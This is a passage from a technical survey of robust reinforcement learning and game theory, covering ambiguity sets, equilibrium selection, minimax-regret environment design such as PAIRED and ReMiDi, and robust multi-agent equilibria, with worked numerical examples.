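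NP-hardness still allows for methods that are slow on some problems. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) shows that projected Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with random noise, can find the global worst case for a fixed policy. The noise helps the search escape kernels that are only locally worst. The paper also gives a faster, approximate method.

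Another drawback of coupling is that the best policy can depend on where the run starts. In the earlier example with states A and B, no single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, even with memory. A company that installs the same controller in two places may therefore need a different policy for each.

### When rectangular sets make sense

Zouitine and colleagues say that real problems rarely satisfy the rectangularity assumption. This is a fair objection for a pendulum with a fixed mass, but less so when the environment can respond differently in each state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system with variables hidden from both the simulator and the agent. The dynamics then seem to the agent to depend on the whole history, so an adversary that can adapt to that history is a reasonable model. The rectangular worst case is exact for an adversary that chooses again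 after seeing each state.

Rectangular sets are also practical because dynamic programming works for them. If the true set is coupled, a designer can still solve the problem for a rectangular set that contains it. The resulting value may be too low, as 0 was in the example with A and B, but it is still a valid lower bound on the policy's return. If that bound is high enough for the application, the designer doesn't need to solve the harder coupled problem.

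## Does it matter which equilibrium is found if all share one worst-case value?

A robust problem can have many equilibria. In the driving example with the middle speed added (8 on a dry road, 5 on ice), ice forms an equilibrium with slow driving, with the middle speed, and with any random mixture of the two. The return is 5 in all of these equilibria, but the same driving policies would return between 6 and 8 on a dry road.

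### Why several equilibria can look harmless

Suppose $(\pi_1,P_1)$ and $(\pi_2,P_2)$ are both equilibria. Then

$$R(\pi_1,P_1)\le R(\pi_1,P_2)\le R(\pi_2,P_2)\le R(\pi_2,P_1)\le R(\pi_1,P_1)$$

The first and third inequalities hold because the adversary cannot lower the return by switching kernels, and the second and fourth hold because the agent cannot raise it by switching policies. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the returns in it are equal.

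The pair $(\pi_1,P_2)$ is also an equilibrium, because its return equals both $R(\pi_2,P_2)$, the highest return any policy can get under $P_2$, and $R(\pi_1,P_1)$, the lowest return $\pi_1$ can get under any kernel. The same argument works for $(\pi_2,P_1)$.

Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Grand-Clément finds the property surprising, since the definition only requires each strategy in a pair to be a best response to the other. It can fail in games that are not zero-sum. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. In a robust problem, two training runs that reach different equilibria produce policies with the same guarantee, so a designer who cares only about the guarantee can use either.

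Interchangeability applies only to the kernels that solve the min-max problem, and a robust policy can have other worst-case kernels. In the coin-tossing example, an agent that tosses a fair coin earns 2.37 for every $p$, so every $p$ is a worst case for that policy. But only $p=0.5$ belongs to an equilibrium. At $p=0.3$ the agent could earn 3.32 by always taking the second action, so tossing the coin is not a best response.

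The value of a state that the policy never visits can also differ between worst-case kernels. In an example from Grand-Clément, a policy's return with $\gamma=0.9$ is 4.5 under every kernel in the set, while the value of one unvisited state ranges from −4.5 to 4.5. A policy can therefore have several worst-case value functions, and a gradient method's step may depend on which one it uses. If the ambiguity set is s-rectangular, one of these functions is the lowest in every state, and solving the worst-case Bellman equation for the policy finds it. In the example, this function gives the unvisited state a value of −4.5.

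### Robust policies that another policy dominates

The real environment is probably not the worst model in the set. In the other models, two robust policies can earn very different amounts.

Grand-Clément gives an example with two models in which the agent is, in effect, looking for a prize. In the first model, action 1 wins a prize worth 1, and in the second, action 2 wins a prize worth 4. The wrong action leaves the agent where it was, and since $\gamma=0.5$, each step of delay halves the prize's value.

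| Actions until the prize is won | Return in first model | Return in second model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, then 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No policy can earn more than 1 in the first model, so the best worst-case return is 1. The policies with returns (1, 2) and (1, 1) both achieve it, and each forms an equilibrium with the first model. But the second is Pareto-dominated, because it repeats an action that has just failed. The worst-case criterion does not penalise this mistake, because action 1 never fails in the first model.

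Grand-Clément proves that, for any finite list of models and any class of policies whose possible returns form a compact set, at least one max-min solution is Pareto-optimal, although not all of them have to be. The proof starts from a max-min solution with the largest sum of returns over the models. If another policy dominated it, that policy would have at least as high a worst-case return, so it would also be a max-min solution, and its sum would be larger, which is a contradiction.

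Pareto optimality alone does not make a policy robust. The policy with returns (0.5, 4) is also Pareto-optimal and has the highest average return, 2.25 against 1.5 for the policy with returns (1, 2), but its worst case is only 0.5. To keep the worst-case guarantee, the designer has to find the robust policies first and then compare their other returns.

The idea comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work for every possible value of uncertain data. In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) argued that the usual methods can return dominated solutions. They showed how to check whether a solution is dominated, and how to find an undominated one, by solving problems no more complex than the original robust problem. They tested their approach on choosing investments, managing stock and planning projects. Their theory covered linear programs.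 Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* to a wider class that includes semidefinite programs, where the unknown is a matrix.

When the return is linear in the uncertain data, no other solution dominates the robust solution with the best return at a nominal point in the interior of the set. If one did, the difference in their returns would be a linear function that is never negative on the set and is zero at the nominal point. Such a function must be zero on the whole set, so the other solution would not be better anywhere.

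The return of a Markov decision process is not linear in the kernel, and this shortcut can fail. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $p$, nominally 0.5. The agent can take a certain 0.5, or it can take a bet that pays 1 if two tosses match. The bet is worth

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.5+2(p-0.5)^2$$

Both choices have a worst-case return and a nominal return of 0.5, but the bet is better for every other $p$.

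*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives two tests for whether a robust policy is undominated. If there is only one robust policy, it is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would also be robust. If there are several, but only one of them has the highest return in the best case, that one is undominated for a similar reason. In the driving example, the best case is a dry road, so the second test selects the middle speed. The method runs robust value iteration once for the worst case and once for the best case, the second time using only the actions that robust policies can take. The tests are inconclusive if several policies tie in both cases.

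### The environment-design game

Ties also arise when the criterion is regret instead of return. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing training environments to older rules for decisions under ignorance. Drawing environments at random follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Using an adversary that lowers the return follows Wald's maximin rule, and using one that raises regret follows a rule proposed by Savage.

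The PAIRED algorithm has three learners. The adversary sets the environment's free parameters. The protagonist, the agent the designer wants to train, then plays several episodes in that environment, as does a second agent, the antagonist. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate and the protagonist to lower it.

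If agents earn more reward for solving an environment quickly, the antagonist does best in easy environments. The adversary therefore gains most from building the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder environments.

If the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play a best response, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. This follows from treating the adversary and the antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game.

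Dennis and colleagues prove that any policy minimising worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable environment under two conditions. First, a single policy must be able to succeed in all of those environments. Second, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns among successes or among failures. The policy that always succeeds then has a regret smaller than the gap in every environment. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret there at least as large as the gap, so it does not minimise worst-case regret.

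They tested the trained agents on unseen, hand-designed mazes, with 50 trials per maze. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Agents trained against a return-lowering adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random environments solved neither maze. They also tested a one-legged hopper, where the adversary could apply forces to the joints, up to a limit that rose over the first 300 rounds. Once the limit was gone, the return-lowering adversary drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

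### Why training can stagnate

The guarantee of success holds only if one policy can succeed everywhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when no such policy exists.

Suppose the adversary can choose ordinary mazes or T-mazes. A T-maze ends in a junction with the goal hidden on the left or the right, and the agent cannot tell the two versions apart. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one. An agent that picks a side at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both versions, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. In an ordinary maze, the agent receives 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret there is never more than 0.9.

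Once the agent turns left or right with equal probability in T-mazes, the adversary's best choice is to show it only T-mazes, with each version half the time. An agent that can solve every ordinary maze and an agent that can solve none are both in equilibrium with this adversary, and both have a worst-case regret of 1. Which one the algorithm produces depends on chance and on where training starts. Because ordinary mazes no longer appear, an agent that can't solve them never learns to. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

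The dominated policy in the prize example is flawed in the same way, because the agent behaves badly in situations that the equilibrium adversary never creates. Solving the robust Bellman equation in every state corrects bad behaviour in unvisited states, but it does not break every tie. The driving example has only one state, and slow driving is optimal there even though the middle speed dominates it.

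### Refining the solution level by level

Beukman and colleagues address this by solving a sequence of games. The first is the ordinary regret game, which gives a policy $\pi_1$ and a set of levels (settings of the environment) that the adversary uses. In the second game, the adversary may use only the remaining levels. The agent must keep following $\pi_1$ in any history that $\pi_1$ could have produced in the first set of levels, but it can change its behaviour elsewhere. Each later game builds on the previous one in the same way, until the adversaries have used every level.

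At each stage the agent could keep its old policy, so the worst-case regret on the remaining levels cannot rise. Its regret on earlier levels stays the same because it still behaves the same way there. The final policy therefore still minimises the worst-case regret overall. After every history that can occur, it also acts like a Bayesian agent choosing optimally under some belief about which level it is in.

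The restriction to new histories is essential, because reconsidering a decision midway can destroy the guarantee that the original plan gave. Suppose there are two levels, A and B, and the agent sees a signal that is right 99% of the time before betting \$100 on which level it is in. Following the signal earns \$98 on average, a regret of \$2 in either level. If the agent instead minimises worst-case regret afresh after seeing the signal, it bets on each level with probability 0.5, because both are still possible. Its regret in the whole problem then rises to \$100.

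The algorithm, ReMiDi (short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), builds on Robust PLR, which generates random levels, keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer and trains the agent only on the buffer. ReMiDi does the same for a fixed number of rounds and then starts a new buffer. It leaves a level out of the new buffer if the agent's whole episode there looks the same as in a level from an earlier buffer. A single network plays all the levels, and ReMiDi updates it only on the parts of an episode that differ from earlier levels.

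Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR and with a version of Robust PLR that keeps the levels with the lowest return. They used exact regret where they could compute it, so that the results would reflect the limits of the objective rather than those of an approximation. Each main result comes from ten training runs.

The simplest test had six one-step levels in three pairs, and the agent could not tell the two levels in a pair apart. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 1 in the hardest pair and 0.175 in each of the other two. A policy with regret as high as 1 on the easier pairs can still be optimal in the plain regret game. Training on the plain game soon reached the overall minimum of 1 but did not reach 0.175 on the easier pairs, while ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

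In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, and a level could either show the answer or hide it. Levels that hid the answer multiplied the rewards by 10, so even the best guessing strategy had a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on levels that showed it could not exceed 2. When the answer was hidden, both methods were right about one time in 64, as expected from guessing. When it was shown, ReMiDi was always right and Robust PLR failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

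The robot test mixed walking tasks with levels where the agent guessed the sign of one number for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the return for walking without disturbances, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Lowest-return levels | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
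| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

ReMiDi also solved more unseen mazes when half the randomly generated training levels were T-mazes, and when the agent was blindfolded in half the levels. In the blindfold experiment, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels but still solved many test mazes, so stagnation did not always stop the agent from learning to solve mazes.

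These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Beukman and colleagues designed every test except a simple control to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also has to check whether an earlier level could have produced the same episode, which was easy in these deterministic environments. In a noisy one, the designer could treat the random seed as part of the level, or train a model to estimate how likely the episode was in earlier levels. In theory the algorithm may need as many stages as there are levels, but the experiments used only two to four.

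### Later work on regret

Later papers have concentrated on how to score a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret $G$ over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$ into two parts, where $V$ is the expected return:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda)=\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Bigr]+\min_{\pi'}G(\pi';\Lambda)$$

The bracket is how far the agent falls short of the best single policy for that distribution, and training can reduce it. The last term is regret that remains whatever the agent does. For an even mix of the two T-mazes, the bracket is 0 and the last term is 1, so more training on that mix cannot reduce the regret.

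*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes learnability as a leading alternative to regret. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$. This is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. Choosing levels by learnability would mostly avoid the hidden levers, where $p=1/64$ gives only about 0.015. But this solves only part of the problem, because an agent that tosses a coin in a T-maze solves it half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest possible score even though there is nothing left to learn.

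*TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes for exact regret besides PAIRED's second agent. One averages how much better an episode went than the agent's value estimates predicted, counting only the positive errors. The other replaces the best possible return with the highest return seen so far on the level. Beukman and colleagues think such imperfect measures are one reason stagnation has been rare in practice. But neither substitute rules out stagnation, since a lucky guess in a T-maze raises both scores.

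### Choosing among robust policies

Removing dominated policies may still leave several to choose from. Suppose three driving policies have the following returns:

| Policy | Ice | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 11 |

A, B and C all have a worst-case return of 5, and none dominates another. Maximising the nominal return selects A if the nominal model is a wet road. Maximising the average over the three conditions selects B, and maximising the best case selects C.

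Maximising the nominal return requires a best estimate of the model that the designer trusts. This is usually available because the ambiguity set was built around it. With an sa-rectangular set, the extra computation is small. The designer uses the robust Bellman equation to find the equally good actions in each state, then solves an ordinary decision problem restricted to those actions. As the coin bet shows, this rule can still select a dominated policy if that policy ties with a better one under the nominal model.

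Maximising the average requires weights for the models. If there are finitely many models and every weight is positive, the selected policy is undominated. The weights are in effect a prior, and designers often choose the robust approach because they don't have one. The computation can also be hard. The max-min problem is a linear program when only the rewards differ between models, but Grand-Clément notes that when the transitions differ, both this problem and maximising a plain average are NP-hard in general, even with two models.

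Refining level by level needs no probabilities. Applied to returns, it would exclude ice and compare the worst returns under the remaining conditions, which selects A. The full rule, leximin, continues to the third-worst outcome and so on. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues is weaker because it breaks ties only on levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. It requires a new game at every stage, and its guarantees assume each game reaches equilibrium.

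These rules apply only to exact ties. A policy with a return of 4.99 on ice and 20 on a dry road would rank below all three policies in the table. A designer can avoid this by accepting any policy within a small margin of the best worst-case return, but then has to choose the margin.

The remaining option is to postpone the choice until the agent is in use. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) considers agents that may face weak attacks, strong ones or none. Its method builds a finite set of non-dominated policies during training, and the agent later adapts its choice among them. It aims to do better against weak attacks without losing protection against the worst one. This requires repeated episodes, feedback on how well each policy is doing, and conditions that last long enough for the agent to learn.

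How much a driver can lose by adapting depends on which policies are in the set. A driver who switches among A, B and C earns at least 5 every day on any road, and can settle on A if it is wet or C if it is dry. Fast driving, which returns 10 on a dry road and 0 on ice, is also undominated in the original two-speed game. A driver who tries it on the first of ten days and then keeps the better speed earns 100 if the road stays dry, instead of the 60 from always driving slowly. If the road stays icy, the driver earns 45 instead of 50.

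## Where do equilibria with different values arise?

The proof that all equilibria of a robust problem have the same value requires that each player's choice is its best available option and that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The first condition can fail with neural policies, because gradient methods only test small changes. The second does not hold in games among several agents, because each agent has its own reward and worst case.

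### Stable under small changes only

A local equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve by a small change. Suppose the agent picks a number $x$ to raise the following function and the adversary picks $y$ to lower it:

$$f(x,y)=-(x^2-1)^2+0.2x+y^2$$

The adversary's best choice is $y=0$ whatever the agent does. The agent then faces $-(x^2-1)^2+0.2x$, whose slope is zero where $x^3-x=0.05$.

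| $x$ | Value at $y=0$ | Shape for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.024 | 0.202 | Highest peak |
| −0.050 | −1.005 | Bottom of the valley |
| −0.974 | −0.197 | Lower peak |

Both peaks give local equilibria, but only the higher one gives a Nash equilibrium. An agent at the lower peak would do better at any $x$ between about 0.65 and 1.29, but it has to cross the valley to get there. The equal-value proof, which assumes that the agent cannot gain by switching to the other equilibrium's policy, therefore does not apply here.

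Gradient ascent with small steps climbs the peak on its side of the valley. If the starting $x$ is uniformly random between −2 and 2, the agent ends at the lower peak about 49% of the time. This behavior is typical of gradient methods. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that when both players of a zero-sum game follow their gradients, every local equilibrium with strict curvature attracts nearby starting points. The algorithm in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) avoids stationary points that are not local equilibria, but can still stop at a local equilibrium with a poor value. According to *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020), local equilibria have strict curvature in almost all zero-sum games of this kind, so a slight change to the game would not remove the poor ones.

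Whether the value at a local equilibrium is the policy's true worst case depends on which player is stuck. An agent stuck at the lower peak has a worse policy than it could have, but −0.197 is that policy's true worst case. If the adversary is stuck instead, the return at the local equilibrium is about 0.20 while the policy's true worst case is about −0.20, so the designer would overestimate the return the policy guarantees.

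### How a network adds a second value

Substituting $u=-(x^2-1)^2+0.2x$ reduces the payoff $f$ to the simpler form $u+y^2$. If the agent could choose $u$ directly from its attainable values, which go up to 0.202, the payoff would be linear in $u$ and convex in the adversary's choice $y$, and every local equilibrium would have the value 0.202. The lower peak appears only because the agent controls $u$ through $x$.

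The same is true of a neural policy, because the agent adjusts weights that determine the action probabilities. Suppose the driver's probability of driving slowly is a weight $\theta$, cut off at 0 and 1. At $\theta=-1$ the driver always goes fast and earns 0 on ice. A small change in $\theta$ has no effect, so this is a local equilibrium with value 0, although the underlying game has the single value 5.

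At both bad points, a small change in the parameters cannot change the quantity that matters. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) excludes such points by assuming that each player can always change every underlying variable by adjusting its parameters, and notes that spurious equilibria can emerge otherwise. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which players control the inputs of smooth functions, and the outputs of those functions enter an ordinary zero-sum game. In some of these games, a random starting point has a positive probability of leading to an equilibrium that does not solve the max-min problem.

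Flokas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021) prove in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* that if the underlying game is strictly convex-concave, gradient play typically reaches its true solution. But strict curvature alone is not enough. Subtracting $u^2$ from the payoff above makes the underlying game strictly concave for the agent, yet the lower peak remains.

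Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, give conditions under which training two neural networks against each other reaches the true equilibrium with high probability. Each player has a two-layer network with random Gaussian starting weights, and the players take turns making gradient steps. The networks must be wide enough that the weights stay close to their starting values while small changes in them can still move the outputs in every direction. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training samples, compared with linear growth in ordinary minimisation. The theorem also requires a strongly convex-concave payoff in which the players' outputs interact only through a product of the two. A discounted return, in which probabilities multiply over many steps, generally lacks this form.

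Zeng and colleagues found paths between the weights of large networks. When only the rewards are uncertain, these paths rule out an isolated lower peak for any fixed reward function.

### Several agents, each with its own worst case

In a robust Markov game, several agents act in the same environment, and each has its own reward and its own ambiguity set. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, describe it as a game between $n$ agents and $n$ adversaries, one for each agent. A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies $\pi^\star$ in which no agent can raise its own worst-case return by changing its policy alone:

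$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_i}R_i(\pi^\star,P)=\max_{\pi_i}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi^\star_{-i},P)\quad\text{for every agent }i$$

Here $\pi^\star_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the agents except $i$.

Such equilibria can have different values even when the agents' rewards are exactly opposed. Suppose two players bet 1 on a contest and each chooses format A or format B. Each player's nominal chance of winning is always 0.5, but the outcome is harder to forecast for some combinations of formats.

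| Formats chosen | First player's chance of winning | Worst-case return of each player |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.1 |
| Both B | 0.35 to 0.65 | −0.3 |
| One of each | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.5 |

The players are in a robust Nash equilibrium when both choose A or both choose B, because a player who switches alone drops to −0.5. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, and the value to each is about −0.37. These equilibria are not interchangeable, because if one player follows the A equilibrium and the other follows the B equilibrium, each gets −0.5.

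In any single model, one player's expected winnings are the other's losses. But the first player's worst case is a chance of 0.45 and the second player's is a chance of 0.55, so their worst-case returns do not sum to zero. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) identifies this as the reason the usual duality fails for robust games with opposed rewards. This also makes the games harder to solve. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players with opposed but uncertain rewards. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with a payoff table is also PPAD-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for it.

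Contamination sets are an exception. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for learning robust Nash equilibria in two-player games with opposed rewards and contamination sets. With a uniform radius, the adversary's contribution is constant, so the two players' worst-case returns have a fixed sum. The players' interests therefore remain opposed, and all equilibria have the same value.

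*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the policies must be an equilibrium in every model of the set. An agent who learns the true model then has no reason to deviate, but such an equilibrium may not exist. In the driving example, which has a single agent, there is none because no speed is best on both a dry road and ice. Letting each agent gain up to some tolerance by deviating helps only if the tolerance is large enough. For the driver, it must be at least 2.2, the lowest worst-case regret. When several equilibria qualify, He and Parker choose the one with the highest worst-case total return.

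### Why a Nash backup needs a selection rule

In a game, the natural form of dynamic programming is a Nash backup, which computes an equilibrium at each state and passes its values back. Suppose that, before the contest, the first player can withdraw by paying the second 0.2. Entering is worth −0.1 to the first player if both will choose A and −0.3 if both will choose B, so the first player should enter in the first case and withdraw in the second. The backup therefore has no definite result until somebody specifies which equilibrium to use, and both players have to follow the same rule for selecting it.

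*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this as one of three obstacles to Nash backups in general. Another is that the backup may magnify small differences, so the usual convergence proof fails. For example, suppose two agents choose between two meeting places and receive nothing if they choose differently. At the station, the first agent receives 3 and the second receives 1. At the harbour, they receive 1 and 2.99. A rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest total selects the station. If the second agent's reward at the harbour rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the rule selects the harbour, and the first agent's value drops from 3 to 1.

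The remaining obstacle is that the values the backup stores for each joint action can be identical in two games with different equilibria. So no rule that uses only these values can find a stationary equilibrium in every game.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small payoff error can cause a large change in the selected policy. In its example, two agents earn 1 each if both take the first action, $\alpha$ each if both take the second, and 0 otherwise. Standard selection rules choose the first action when $\alpha<1$ and the second when $\alpha>1$. If one agent estimates $\alpha$ as 0.99 and the other as 1.01, they choose different actions and each earn 0 instead of about 1.

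Roch and Wang prove that a robust Nash iteration for average reward converges under strong assumptions. The ambiguity set must be compact and convex, and each state must be reachable from every other under every deterministic joint policy and every kernel in the set. The iteration must also select one of two kinds of equilibrium at every state. One kind gives every agent the highest return it could get from any joint action. The other is a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating and none loses if the others deviate. The stated assumption omits the requirement about the others deviating, but the proof uses it. In the contest, the equilibrium where both agents choose A is of one of these kinds. In the meeting game, no equilibrium is of either kind, since the agents prefer different places and each loses if the other deviates.

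The published conditions also need a restriction on cycles. Suppose the environment alternates between two states, with a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other, and neither player has any choices. The state estimates start at (0, 0) and become (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The iteration stops only when both estimates change by the same amount, which never happens. Averaging each new estimate with the old one, a standard remedy, works here.

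Roch and Wang offer a second algorithm that needs no selection rule. It reduces a measure of the agents' combined errors that is zero only at a robust equilibrium. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach a stationary point of a smoothed version of this measure, but that point may not be an equilibrium.

If the designer sets no rule for selecting an equilibrium, the learning process determines the outcome and can lead to a poor one. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents share one reward and three pure equilibria have rewards of 10, 6 and 4. If one agent plays the action for 10 and the other plays the action for 6, the reward is −20, while the third action never gives less than 0. When the partner explores at random, the three actions give average rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so two independent learners settle on the equilibrium with a reward of 4.

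### Correlated equilibria

One response is to coordinate the agents through a mediator, which draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own recommended action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying a recommendation after receiving it. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore all recommendations. In the robust versions, each agent judges gains by its own worst-case return.

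Coordination can raise equilibrium returns. In one version of the game of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. According to Garrido-Merchán, the best Nash equilibrium has a total return of about 9.3, and the best correlated equilibrium has 10.5. In the correlated equilibrium, half the time a mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. Always swerving would give a total of 12, but it isn't an equilibrium because each driver would then prefer to go straight.

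Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear, and simple learning rules approach them when each agent adapts independently. The remaining difficulty is the amount of data needed. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $A_i$ the number of agent $i$'s actions and $\tau$ the permitted error. Let $D=\min\{H,1/\epsilon\}$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest radius. With a generative model, the following numbers of samples are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

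| Source | Ambiguity set | Robust equilibrium | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Total variation | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\tau^2$ |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | Coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\tau^2$ |
| Wang | Total variation | Coarse correlated | $SH^5D^4\max_i A_i/\tau^4$ |

The product in the first row grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is hard to avoid with total variation sets because the worst case of an average differs from the average of worst cases. Wang gives an example with two next states, worth 0 and 1, and a radius of 0.5. One joint action leads to the state worth 0 and another to the state worth 1. The worst-case means for these actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Mixing the two distributions first gives each state probability 0.5, and the worst-case mean is then 0.

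A single observed next state is therefore not enough for an unbiased estimate. Wang's algorithm draws a batch of next states for one joint action at a time, and all the agents learn from the same batch. With ten steps, a radius of 0.1, a permitted error of 1 and five actions per agent, Wang's upper bound is about 20 times smaller than the upper bound of Shi and colleagues when there are ten agents, but 160 times larger when there are five agents. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which grows only with the largest number of actions any one agent has. Wang's upper bound is still 100,000 times higher than this lower bound in the example.

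A coarse correlated equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee, because an agent may still gain by disobeying some of the mediator's instructions. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they go through the same door and 0 if they choose different doors or both stand still. An agent who goes through a door while the other stands still earns 0.5. In 90% of rounds, the mediator sends both agents to the same randomly chosen door, and in the rest it tells both to stand still. Obeying earns 0.9 on average, while always choosing the left door earns 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent told to stand still could earn 0.5 instead of 0 by disobeying.

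Correlation also requires a signal that all the agents receive during use, and it does not solve the selection problem. In the contest, a public coin that chooses between A and B for both players is another equilibrium, and the mediator can produce any value from −0.3 to −0.1 by changing the coin's bias.

### Smoothed and risk-averse equilibria

Gonzales and colleagues avoid sudden jumps by having agents respond gradually. In their risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, each agent gives better actions higher probability but never rules out the others. Agents also guard against changes in the environment and in each other's behaviour, with a penalty for changes far from the expected ones. With enough smoothing and risk aversion, the equilibrium is unique, and a small error in the payoffs changes the policy by at most a fixed multiple of that error.

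The drawback of smoothing is that agents no longer play exact best responses. In the game with $\alpha=1$ and no risk aversion, suppose each agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda q}$, where $q$ is the action's expected payoff. For $\lambda>2$ there are still three equilibria. For $\lambda\le2$ the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each action with equal probability, so they no longer coordinate and earn 0.5 each instead of 1.

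Gonzales and colleagues found that, on coordination tasks, the method performed competitively when agents played with their training partners and was substantially more robust than Nash-based methods when they played with unfamiliar ones. A designer who expects unfamiliar partners may accept a lower return with familiar ones.

### Commitment

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the policy that earns it the most, given that the follower will see it and play a best response. If the follower has several best responses, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes it plays the one that is best for the leader, and a weak one assumes it plays the one that is worst for the leader. Garrido-Merchán gives the following example, where each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

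| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

When the leader and follower move at the same time, the leader plays top, which is better for it in both columns, and the follower plays left, so the leader gets 2. If instead the leader commits to playing top with probability $p<0.5$, the follower prefers right and the leader gets $3+p$. At $p=0.5$ the follower is indifferent, and under the strong version the leader gets 3.5.

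Commitment settles the leader's value but can leave the follower worse off. Here, the follower's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The solution is also fragile if the leader chooses a probability too close to the follower's point of indifference. Suppose the leader chooses $p=0.49$, but the follower's payoff for top and left is really 1.05. The follower then plays left, and the leader gets 1.49 instead of 3.49. Choosing $p=0.48$ would prevent this and lower the leader's payoff by only 0.01. Commitment works only if the follower can observe it and believes it.

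An agent that cannot rely on a signal or a commitment can treat the other agents as part of the adversary. In the contest, choosing A with probability 1/3 guarantees a worst-case return of about −0.37 whatever the other player does. This is much worse than the −0.1 both players would get by choosing A, but it doesn't depend on any agreement.

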